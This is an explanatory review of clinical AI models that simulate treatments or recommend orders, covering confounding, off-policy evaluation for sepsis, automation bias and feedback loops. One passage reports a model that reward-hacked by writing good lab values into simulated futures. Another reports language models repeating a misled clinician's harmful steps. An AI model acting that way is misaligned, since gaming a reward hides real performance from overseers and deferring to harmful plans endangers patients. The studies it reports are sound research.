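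In the ROSE trial, early treatment with a muscle-paralyzing drug did not change mortality among patients with severe lung failure. In TWICE's simulation, based on 36 patients, the drug raised the predicted risk of death by 1.3 points (confidence interval −2.6 to +5.1), which is consistent with the trial's result. But no single order, including pantoprazole, changed TWICE's predicted risk of death by more than 2.5 points in either simulated trial, and a model that responds so little to any order will match every trial that finds no effect.

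RECOVERY is a better test because the drug worked. Among COVID-19 patients on ventilators, dexamethasone reduced deaths within 28 days by about a third (rate ratio 0.64, interval 0.51 to 0.81). TWICE's simulation of 32 patients gave a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.88 to 1.04), so it missed most or all of the benefit. The comparison is imperfect because TWICE doesn't have COVID-19 test results, and the researchers identified the simulated patients by a diagnosis code recorded at discharge.

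The drug's estimated effect also depended on the length of the simulated futures. When the researchers stopped the ROSE futures at 4,096 tokens, the paralyzing drug appeared to raise the risk of death by 14 percentage points, and at 8,192 tokens by 8 points. The excess disappeared at 32,768 tokens, the limit they had chosen in advance because it left the fewest futures undecided.

### Is the model or the record at fault?

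To find out whether TWICE caused the problem, Lyu and colleagues estimated the same effects with two standard methods for observational data. One was inverse-probability weighting. The other, an S-learner, trains a model to predict the outcome from the patient's history and the treatment, then compares its predictions for the same patient with and without the treatment.

| Effect on the target | True direction | TWICE | S-learner |
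|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine for low blood pressure | Better | −1.4 points | −14.7 points |
| Insulin for high potassium | Better | +1.8 points | −11.0 points |

The S-learner got both directions wrong by wide margins. Inverse-probability weighting also got the direction wrong for norepinephrine, at −22.7 points, but there were so few comparable patients that its interval included zero. The researchers conclude that the failure comes from the contents of the records as well as the design of their model. Doctors act on things that nobody records in a structured field, so no method that relies on those fields can fully adjust for them.

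TWICE's smaller errors don't necessarily show better causal knowledge. Inserting one order changed its predictions by only a few points in either direction, which limits both how wrong and how right it can be. The researchers also tested whether adding a treatment to the records of patients who had actually received it improved the forecast. It did not clearly do so for any of the 26 treatment-outcome pairs.

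The specific side effects still suggest that TWICE has learned some of what drugs do, as well as when doctors order them. That could help a doctor who has decided to give insulin and wants to know which patients are at risk of low blood sugar. The researchers suggest adding notes and images, which should reduce the bias because they contain some of the doctors' reasons, though other reasons are never recorded.

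### Other models that simulate treatments

In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) ran a similar experiment on a smaller generative event model. For each comparison, they copied the histories of 500 patients, forced a different drug into each copy, and compared the simulated results. Nine of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference, and the researchers counted the direction as correct in six.

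Only four of the six predictions are evidence about what drugs do. The model correctly predicted that warfarin slows clotting and that steroids raise blood sugar, and it predicted the expected direction of potassium change in two comparisons of diuretics (drugs that make patients pass more urine). It also predicted that vasopressors raise mortality by 6.9 points, which the researchers counted as correct because it matches the pattern in the records. They say this pattern is confounding by indication, meaning that sicker patients are more likely to be given vasopressors. An order recommender that used the estimate would advise against vasopressors.

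The errors included a failed null control, in which statins appeared to raise blood sugar slightly, and a prediction that insulin raises blood sugar. TWICE correctly predicted that insulin makes low blood sugar more likely, possibly because doctors in its test were giving insulin for high potassium, so the order was a weak sign of the patient's blood sugar. In FlatASCEND's test, doctors usually gave insulin for high blood sugar.

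Sainsbury and colleagues also tried to improve the model by rewarding simulated futures with better laboratory values. This training made the model lose all three correct drug effects it had learned on an earlier dataset. It had instead learned the easier approach of writing good results directly into the futures of treated patients. Because the reward and the test used the same laboratory values, the model could get a high reward without learning anything about the drugs.

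A result that matches doctors' expectations can also be misleading. Pande, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialysis Risk Prediction and Treatment Effect Estimation for AKI patients*, added and removed drugs in the records of 81,401 patients to see how the predicted risk of dialysis changed. Loop diuretics, which doctors give when the body holds too much fluid, appeared to raise the risk. The researchers call this consistent with clinical expectations because patients on these drugs tend to have more severe disease. But more severe disease would produce the same result even if the drugs were harmless.

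The closest agreement with trials comes from outside hospital care. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthFormer, a model trained on 667 kinds of measurement, such as blood tests, sleep and diet, from a research cohort of more than 15,000 people. The researchers generated artificial patients to match the participants of published trials, added the treatment and compared the predicted change with the trial's result. The predicted direction of change matched the trial's in all 41 comparisons, and 30 predictions fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

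| Treatment and outcome | Change in trial | HealthFormer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ezetimibe, LDL cholesterol | 18.6% lower | 18.1% lower |
| Amlodipine, systolic blood pressure | 7.5% lower | 7.9% lower |
| Rosuvastatin, LDL cholesterol | 46% lower | 24.7% lower |
| High-dose semaglutide, body weight | 14.9% lower | 8.3% lower |
| Ramipril, systolic blood pressure | 2.4% lower | 10.1% lower |

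The model predicted the right direction in all 41 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because nearly all the comparisons described involve treatments that improved the outcome. A model that predicted improvement after any treatment would also score close to 41 out of 41. The predicted effect sizes are better evidence. They were often close to the actual sizes, although the model underestimated the effects of the strongest drugs by up to half. A treatment with the opposite effect or an inert drug would have been a useful addition. The setting was also easier than intensive care, because study visits follow a schedule and don't depend on somebody being worried about the patient. Lutsker and colleagues say their model predicts associations and doesn't estimate causal effects.

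### Asking for a good outcome

Another idea is to give the model the result the doctor wants. In *Clinical Decision Transformer*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model on data from 4,788 patients with diabetes. The outcome was A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Each training sequence began with the lowest A1c the patient later reached, followed by the patient's history and prescriptions. To get a recommendation, the user replaces that number with a goal, such as a normal A1c, and the model predicts the prescriptions that would go with it.

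When the goal was a normal A1c, the estimated A1c at the next admission was 0.09 percentage points lower with the model's recommendations than with the doctors' own prescriptions, and when the goal was deliberately high, it was 0.07 points higher. These differences are small, since one diabetes drug typically lowers A1c by half a point or more. Both estimates come from a second model that Lee and colleagues trained on the same kind of records, so they would share any bias from unrecorded reasons for prescribing.

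Goal prompting doesn't remove confounding by indication. In the norepinephrine example, 632 of the 1,000 patients recovered, and 96 of those had received the drug. A model prompted for recovery would give norepinephrine a probability of 96 ÷ 632, or 15%, compared with 20% without a stated goal. Asking for a good outcome makes the model imitate the care of patients who were going to do well anyway.

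### Reinforcement learning for sepsis

Reinforcement learning is meant to use outcomes more directly. A typical system for sepsis chooses among 25 combinations of vasopressor dose and intravenous fluid every four hours. It gets a reward at the end of the stay if the patient survives and a penalty if not. It uses past stays to estimate the long-run value of each combination for each kind of patient, then recommends the combination with the highest value. The best-known example is the AI Clinician of 2018.

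These systems can easily overrate treatments that doctors seldom gave to similar patients, because the records contain few outcomes that would correct the estimate. Pei, Bo and colleagues try to limit this in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026). They trained a language model to imitate clinicians' doses and had it propose eight treatments at each step. A separate network, trained on outcomes, then picked the one with the highest estimated value. The system can therefore recommend only treatments that are plausible for a clinician according to the imitation model.

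On 500 held-out patients from Beth Israel Deaconess, the estimated value of the system's choices was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians' own. The scale runs from −1 for death to +1 for survival, and each four-hour step before the outcome shrinks the value by 1%. With about ten steps per patient, a group with no deaths would score about 0.92. Taken literally, 0.881 would mean that about 2% of these patients would have died under the system's choices, whereas 15% actually died. No change in fluid and vasopressor doses is likely to save that many people. Pei and colleagues warn that the values aren't changes in mortality.

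### Why logged data can't settle it

The estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy, or way of choosing treatments, to estimate the results of another. The basic method, importance sampling, gives patient i the weight

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ μ(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the treatment that the patient got at step t, sₜ is the patient's condition, π is the probability of that treatment under the new policy and μ is its probability under the clinicians' practice. The estimate is a weighted average of the outcomes. Patients whose care happened to match the new policy count heavily, and the others hardly count.

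This is difficult because the ratios multiply. Suppose the new policy always makes one particular choice and clinicians make it half the time. After ten steps, only one patient in 1,024 will have received the recommended treatment throughout, and that patient gets a weight of 1,024. A test group of 500 will probably contain no such patient. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) makes the same point about sepsis and concludes that all such estimators are unreliable for it.

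A common check is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal and falls toward 1 as one patient's weight dominates the total. For Pei and colleagues' system it was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight, even after the researchers capped each ratio at 20, which affected 47% of the ratios. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), on the choice of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 94 out of 44,894, or about 0.2%, against a commonly recommended minimum of 10%.

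Pei and colleagues combined the weights with a model that predicts outcomes directly. That model also favored their system when used alone, but it has to extrapolate wherever clinicians rarely gave the recommended dose. They also tested a policy modeled on the AI Clinician. The outcome model alone predicted better results for this policy than for the clinicians, while the combined method gave it a value far below the clinicians'. At a hospital in Beijing, the researchers kept the recommendations closer to local practice so that the weights stayed reasonable, and their system's advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval that included zero.

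A bad policy can also look good. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis. Sixty are mildly ill and get no drugs, and three of them die. The other 40 are critically ill and get drugs, and 17 die. Importance sampling would evaluate a policy of never giving drugs using only the 60 untreated patients, and would estimate its mortality at 5%, although 20% of all the patients died. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes this problem and does not use off-policy evaluation. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) evaluates both the AI Clinician and a policy of giving no drugs to show why such estimates need scrutiny.

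The AI Clinician's developers accept much of this. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they write that little can be inferred from cases where the system and the clinicians disagree, whichever is right. A recommendation would change treatment only in those cases.

### What would justify a claim of benefit

A randomized trial removes the link between the patient's condition and the treatment. If a coin had decided who got norepinephrine in the example, each group of 500 would have contained about 400 patients with a passing dip and 100 in shock. About 72% would have recovered with the drug and 58% without it. That is the true difference of 14 points, and the trial would have found it even if nobody had recorded the mottled skin. A trial of one drug supports recommending that drug for similar patients, but it doesn't validate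 a model that chooses among hundreds of orders. The model's own choices need a trial too.

Natural experiments can help where a trial isn't feasible. Suppose each patient goes to the next free doctor. Half the doctors give norepinephrine to 90% of their patients of either kind, and the other half give it to 10%. Then 70.6% of the first group's patients would recover, compared with 59.4% of the second group's. Dividing the 11.2-point gap in recovery by the 80-point gap in prescribing gives 14 points, the true effect. This works only if the two groups of doctors have similar patients and treat them alike in every other way. Lyu and colleagues tried to use changes in ventilator pressure as a natural experiment but couldn't score them, partly because TWICE's ten value groups were often too coarse to register the change.

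Tests with inert drugs and opposite treatments are much cheaper because they need only stored records and a computer. They can show that a method is wrong but not that it is right, because a model may pass every test and still be biased for the next drug. Any developer who claims that a model can compare treatments should at least report the results of these tests, along with simulations of trials in which the drug worked and trials in which it didn't.

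Until a model passes such tests, developers could take the drug's effect from a trial and use the model only to estimate the patient's risk. RECOVERY found that dexamethasone reduced deaths among ventilated patients by about 36%. If that proportion holds for everyone, the drug lowers a 40% risk of dying by about 14 percentage points and a 10% risk by fewer than 4. This is safer than simulating the drug, but it requires the model's risk estimates to be well calibrated for patients who don't get the drug. For the 26 patients in the ROSE simulation who hadn't received the paralyzing drug, TWICE predicted an average risk of death of 54%, but 31% of them died.

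## What happens when clinicians follow the recommendations?

A recommender's mistakes reach patients only if a clinician signs the orders, so if the list for the man with pneumonia shows vancomycin, his doctor can ignore it. Experiments differ widely on how often doctors reject bad advice. On a simulated ward, intensive care doctors would have stopped 83% of dangerous doses that they believed came from an AI. In a mammogram test, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was wrong. Physicians who tried OrderRex used its suggestions in nearly every case, but their orders were no more appropriate on average.

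### Accepting a wrong suggestion and missing an absent one

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion with too little checking. It can cause commission errors, in which the clinician acts on wrong advice, such as signing the vancomycin order because it is on the list. It can also cause omission errors, in which the clinician misses something because it wasn't on the list. If the man had skinned wild rabbits the week before, a list built from structured data would leave out streptomycin, and a doctor working through it might never ask him about animals.

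Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. One drug on each patient's list could cause serious harm. Depending on the scenario, the software gave no alerts, correct alerts or wrong ones. When the alerts were wrong, the software flagged a safe drug and failed to flag the harmful one.

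| Share of scenarios in which the student | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful drug (omission error) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe drug (commission error) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most mistakes. But students missed the harmful drug much more often when faulty software was checking for errors than when they knew no software was checking. They could look up any drug in a built-in reference, and the researchers had told them to double-check. Interruptions and longer cases made no clear difference. Qualified doctors know more about drugs, so they might do better.

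Omission errors are harder to find in real records than commission errors, because the log has no trace of an order that nobody thought of. One example of commission errors comes from a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care. The study looked at heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting.

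### OrderRex in simulated cases

The most direct evidence on order recommenders comes from the OrderRex trial by Kumar and colleagues. Each of 43 physicians treated five simulated cases, including meningitis, a blood clot in the lung and a bleeding vein in the gullet. The two lists of suggestions appeared in three of the five cases, chosen at random for each physician. The cases changed with the physician's orders. For example, the patient with meningitis got worse if the physician waited for a head scan before ordering antibiotics. Physicians could use ordinary search and the hospital's order sets in every case.

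Four internists from the research team then scored each order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). Their independent scores agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation 0.51), so they met to settle on a common score.

| Median per case | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Number of orders | 15 | 16 |
| Total score | 82 | 91 |
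| Mouse clicks | 56 | 49 |
| Minutes | 5.7 | 6.4 |

Physicians used at least one suggestion in 127 of the 129 cases that had them. The suggestions made no detectable difference to how appropriate each order was. After adjustment for the case and the physician, the average score per order was 0.11 lower with suggestions (confidence interval −0.41 to +0.20). Physicians placed 9% more orders with suggestions (interval 1% to 17%), which explains the higher total score. They clicked less but were not clearly faster. In a survey afterwards, 96% agreed that the system would be useful in their job.

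The researchers conclude that the suggestions did not harm the quality of care, but the trial could hardly have detected much harm. None of the possible orders had a negative score in the case of fever after chemotherapy, and only one did in the case of the lung clot. The trial also included no deliberately bad suggestions, so it can't show how often physicians would have accepted them. The researchers point out that one extra order per case could add up to a large cost across a health system.

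In *Physician Usage and Acceptance of a Machine Learning Recommender System* (2020), an earlier test by much the same group, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues gave 34 physicians five simulated emergencies. Physicians with the recommender placed an average of 17.1 orders per case, 59% of them (about ten) from its lists and the rest from ordinary search. Physicians without it placed 15.8, so most of the suggestions that physicians clicked were probably orders they would have placed anyway.

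### Safe and unsafe doses on a simulated ward

Other experiments have used deliberately bad advice, though not from order recommenders. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors in London, held in a room with a patient mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, then chose again after seeing doses labeled as an AI's recommendation. The researchers had made up all six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

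The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% figure in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. But doctors had asked for one in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation, so a request didn't always mean they had spotted the danger. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse argued for letting the AI's dose go ahead, and two junior doctors gave in.

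Doctors using a real recommender would probably stop fewer bad suggestions than the doctors in the study did. An extreme dose is easy to notice, whereas vancomycin for pneumonia looks normal. The study's doctors also had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients, and the researchers asked them after every case whether to stop the dose.

Eye-tracking glasses successfully recorded the gaze of 19 doctors, half of those in the study. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that these doctors fixed their eyes on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, such as the patient data that most influenced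 the AI's advice, but doctors did not look at these clearly more often when the advice was unsafe. Nor did they look more at the chart or monitor. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

Safe advice can also change what doctors do. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases of sepsis. Some cases came with doses from the AI Clinician, the reinforcement learning system, and others with doses that fellow doctors had chosen. The AI's doses shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour and the colleagues' doses by 70 ml, though the smaller shift could have been chance. The colleagues' doses are closer to what an order recommender shows, since both summarize what other doctors did. But the two sources recommended different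 amounts, so the experiment can't show whether doctors trust an AI more than their peers.

### Trials with planted errors

In a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73% on average and the others 85%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others.

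The average covers all six cases, but only three included flawed advice. If that advice did no harm in the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on average in the cases that included it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

However, both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares flawed advice with good advice. Some of the gap may come from the first group not getting good advice, and physicians with no AI might also have scored below 85%. Lyell and colleagues' experiment included scenarios without alerts, so it gives better evidence that wrong advice is worse than none.

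Experience gives clinicians some protection against incorrect recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), another review, also reports that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

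| Study | What the clinicians saw | Order recommender? | Planted errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Orders ranked from Stanford's records | Yes | No |
| Chiang and colleagues | The same kind of list | Yes | No |
| Lyell and colleagues | Alerts about drug orders | No | Yes |
| Festor and colleagues | Invented sepsis doses | No | Yes |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 86 doctors | Sepsis doses from the AI Clinician | No | No |
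| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Diagnoses from ChatGPT | No | Yes |

None of these studies deliberately put errors in an order recommender's list. That experiment would be easy to run with Stanford's simulated order screen. Researchers could add vancomycin to the list for a low-risk pneumonia patient, leave out one necessary order, and count how many physicians ordered the vancomycin and how many missed the necessary order.

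### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians can also trust software too little. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of an alert system called MedGuard in the outpatient clinics of a Taiwanese hospital throughout 2023. MedGuard raises an alert when nothing in a patient's recorded diagnoses explains a prescribed drug, and it suggests diagnoses that would. Its usual advice is to complete the record, so it is not an order recommender. It flagged 2.3% of 438,558 prescriptions. Doctors accepted its advice for 72% of these at the start of the year and 51% at the end.

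Alert fatigue, in which people stop reading alerts because they see too many, is one possible reason. Another is that the users changed. At first 17 doctors used the system, and by December 44 had used it. Acceptance ranged from 97% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology, so the overall rate depends on which doctors receive the alerts. For example, if the first doctors always accepted 72% of alerts and later ones accepted 40%, the overall rate would fall to 51% once the later doctors received two-thirds of the alerts, even though no doctor had changed their behavior. The researchers adjusted the trend for patients' age and sex but not for the doctor, so they can't separate the two explanations.

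No one checked whether the rejected suggestions were right. Doctors accepted 76% of the suggestions for one common antibiotic combination but 12% of those for dexamethasone. Dexamethasone is a steroid with many uses, so the reason for prescribing it may be harder to guess. The company that makes MedGuard is among the authors' listed affiliations.

The evidence that clinicians under-use recommendations is clearer where the right answer is known. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors examined images of the gullet with an AI's help. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. In only 8% did a correct suggestion lead them to change a wrong diagnosis to the right one. Experts were more likely than the other doctors to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

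*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial that found no sign that doctors copied the AI. A classifier did no better than chance at telling from physicians' notes which visits had used the chatbot, and the trial groups did not differ detectably in the tests or treatments ordered. The physicians may have used their own judgment, or they may have paid the chatbot little attention.

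### When the clinician misleads the model

Clinicians can also influence the software. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model first suggested diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It was then given the case again with a clinician's diagnoses and plan, and instructed to do its own analysis. The clinician was an expert in one condition, and in the other had missed the true diagnosis and proposed steps that could harm the patient.

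After the expert's input, the models included the correct diagnosis 20 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it from that input. After the misguided input, they included the correct diagnosis 5 percentage points less often and repeated many of the harmful steps. The researchers ran each case 20 times, and other clinicians graded how much harm each step could do.

| Possible harm | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
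|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 22% |
| Moderate | 55% | 23% |
| Severe | 41% | 10% |
| Death | 32% | 5% |

The misguided plan influenced some models far more than others. In a single run, it raised GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps by 34 percentage points but Gemini 3 Pro's by less than one. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

The last column shows the effect of a majority vote, which keeps only the steps that appear in most runs. The vote also kept 73% of the helpful steps. It works because many of the harmful steps appeared only occasionally. A vote wouldn't help much with an order recommender's mistakes. If doctors usually give vancomycin to patients like the man with pneumonia, most of TWICE's simulated futures will contain it, and the vote will keep it.

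An order recommender can be steered in the same way, because its input includes earlier orders. Suppose the doctor blames the man's breathlessness on a clot in the lung and orders a blood thinner. The recommender will then tend to suggest the orders that usually accompany a clot, and she may read them as support for her diagnosis.

### Testing the proposed remedies

Showing the AI's reasons, as developers often propose, made no clear difference in the experiment with 86 doctors. The fluid prescription shifted by 85 ml an hour with reasons and 90 ml an hour without them. Reasons can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with a language model. Physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer from the model 77% of the time when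 a citation supported it, compared with 34% when none did. But physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer only 35% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 92% when none did. The questions with and without supporting citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

The kind of explanation given with a recommendation probably matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarizes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A doctor who is told "four in five similar patients got this drug" has nothing to check about her own patient. If she is told "a culture in March grew resistant bacteria," she can confirm it in seconds, and it bears on whether the patient needs vancomycin.

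Showing physicians a model's uncertainty has produced better results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

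A traffic-light warning on a recommendation helps only if the method that sets its color can detect the error. If the color depends on agreement among three order recommenders trained on similar hospitals' logs, a mistaken vancomycin order would probably get a green light, because all three would rate vancomycin highly. An order's predicted probability has the same weakness, since it estimates how likely doctors are to place the order. A light based on guidelines or a pharmacist's rules would be more useful.

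Clinicians can also express uncertainty to the model. Lopez and colleagues tried prompts that described the clinician as inexperienced or expressed doubt about the plan. In three models, the share of mildly or moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in at least one run fell from about 53% to about 20%. For steps that could cause death, it fell only from 30% to 24%, and one of the prompts made GPT-5 worse.

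The remaining idea is to ask for the clinician's plan before showing the suggestion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. *AI Watchdog* says that, for one-off decisions, making people commit to an answer first is more reliable than giving them explanations. But it cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which this and similar measures failed to reduce bias. On the simulated ward in London, every doctor chose a dose before seeing the AI's, and they still let 17% of the unsafe recommendations through.

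On an order screen, this remedy conflicts with the goal of saving time, because a doctor who has typed her whole plan no longer needs a list of likely orders. The screen could instead wait until she is about to sign, then list only the likely orders she hasn't entered. This would still remind her of orders she may have missed, but it would save her much less time.

For models that are easily swayed by a clinician's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before entering the clinician's. An order recommender could do the same by making its list from the record as it stood before the doctor's first order. The doctor's choices and the software's list would then be produced independently, so a disagreement between them would be informative.

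### How suggestions become training data

When a doctor accepts a suggestion, the order enters the log, and a later version of the model learns from it. Suppose doctors place an order for a share h of patients without prompting, and accept the suggestion for a share a of the rest. The share who get the order is then

r = h + a(1 − h)

If doctors would place an order for 60% of patients unprompted (h) and for a fifth of the rest when it is recommended (a), the order rate becomes 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 68%. It stays at 68% if their unprompted rate remains 60%. If their unprompted rate rises to 68%, the next round brings the order rate to 68 + 0.2 × 32, or about 74%.

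| Round | Habits stay the same | Habits move halfway to the new rate | Habits move all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 68% | 71% | 74% |
| 3 | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 | 68% | 79% | 87% |

None of these rounds has added evidence about the order. Habits probably shift, because new staff arrive every year and learn from what they see around them. Even if habits don't shift, retraining can add to the effect, because a model that has learned the 68% rate may put the order higher on the list, where more doctors will accept it.

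The loop can also make uncommon orders rarer. For example, doctors might order one of two equally good drugs for 55% of patients and the other for 45%, while the screen shows only orders above 50%. If doctors accept the first drug for a fifth of the remaining patients, and forget the second a tenth of the time they would have ordered it because it isn't on the list, the rates after one round are 64% and 40.5%. If those rates become habit and the same thing happens again, they reach 71% and 36%. The gap has grown from 10 points, which may have been an accident of local custom, to 35.

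Whether the loop does good or harm depends on which suggestions doctors accept. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients already get the order, and 15 of the other 40 need it. Careful doctors at one hospital might accept the suggestion for eight of those 15. Doctors at another hospital who accept it for eight of the 40 without checking would pick about three who need it and five who don't. Each hospital's log contains 68 orders, so the next model learns the same thing from both.

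A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about the event it predicts, which makes a recommender look better than it is. Here, the share of suggestions that clinicians order rises from 60% to 68% because the screen suggested them, although the model hasn't improved. A hospital that monitors only accuracy would mistake this for an improvement in the model. Predictions of outcomes can instead look worse than they are. If an alarm warns that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the alarm looks wrong.

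Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date as practice changes, but it also speeds up the loop. If records lose half their weight every four months, a rate supported by the Stanford results, then a year after the suggestions first appeared on screen, seven-eighths of the training weight would come from orders that clinicians placed while they could see the suggestions. OrderRex can keep learning from new records, but Kumar and colleagues froze it for their trial using data up to 2014, so the trial gives no evidence about the loop.

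Liu and colleagues' alert system in Taiwan suggests diagnoses based on a patient's drugs. It learned which drugs go with which diagnoses from Taiwan's national insurance database. In one year, doctors accepted 5,681 suggested diagnoses, 334 of them for high blood pressure, and each one went into a patient's record beside the drug that had prompted it. If the hospital's new records reach that database, those suggestions will be part of the evidence a later version is trained on.

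Doctors may keep accepting a recommended order even when it isn't helping. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In its experiments, participants saw an AI's classification and the result of treating or not treating each patient. The problem may be smaller in practice, because doctors have much more information at a bedside, or larger, because real outcomes arrive late and have many causes.

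### Logging suggestions and holding some back

To measure the feedback loop, a hospital first has to record which suggestions appeared on the screen. The log should include each suggestion's rank, the time, the model's version and whether the clinician clicked it, typed the same order or did neither. Clicks alone are a poor measure of influence. In the OrderRex trial, if a physician saw a suggestion and then typed the order by hand, it was counted as a search. In the earlier test, physicians placed about ten orders per case from the lists, but only about one more order in total than they did without them.

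Developers can't correct the training data by deleting accepted suggestions, because doctors would have placed some of those orders anyway. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would have got an order without the suggestion. Doctors click the suggestion for 50 of them and type the order for the other ten. They also click it for eight patients who would not otherwise have got the order. The full log gives an order rate of 68%. If the developers delete the 58 patients with a clicked suggestion, ten of the remaining 42 have the order, which gives 24%. They can't recover the 60% they want because the log doesn't show which eight patients got the order only because of the suggestion.

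Developers can measure how much a suggestion changes ordering by withholding it from some patients at random. Suppose 10,000 patients qualify for a suggestion, and the software hides it for a random 1,000 of them. If the order rate is 60% among those 1,000 and 68% among the others, the estimated effect of the suggestion is eight points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The developers can also use the 1,000 as training data free of that suggestion's direct influence. The method needs far more patients for rare orders. If a suggestion raised an order's rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, the standard error with the same group sizes would be 0.3 points, larger than the effect.

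Researchers already withhold advice at random in simulations. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians each made treatment decisions in four to six cases and received AI advice in all but one, which was used to measure their unaided performance. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (2025), participants chose scans for 50 simulated patients and saw a language model's suggestions for a random 25.

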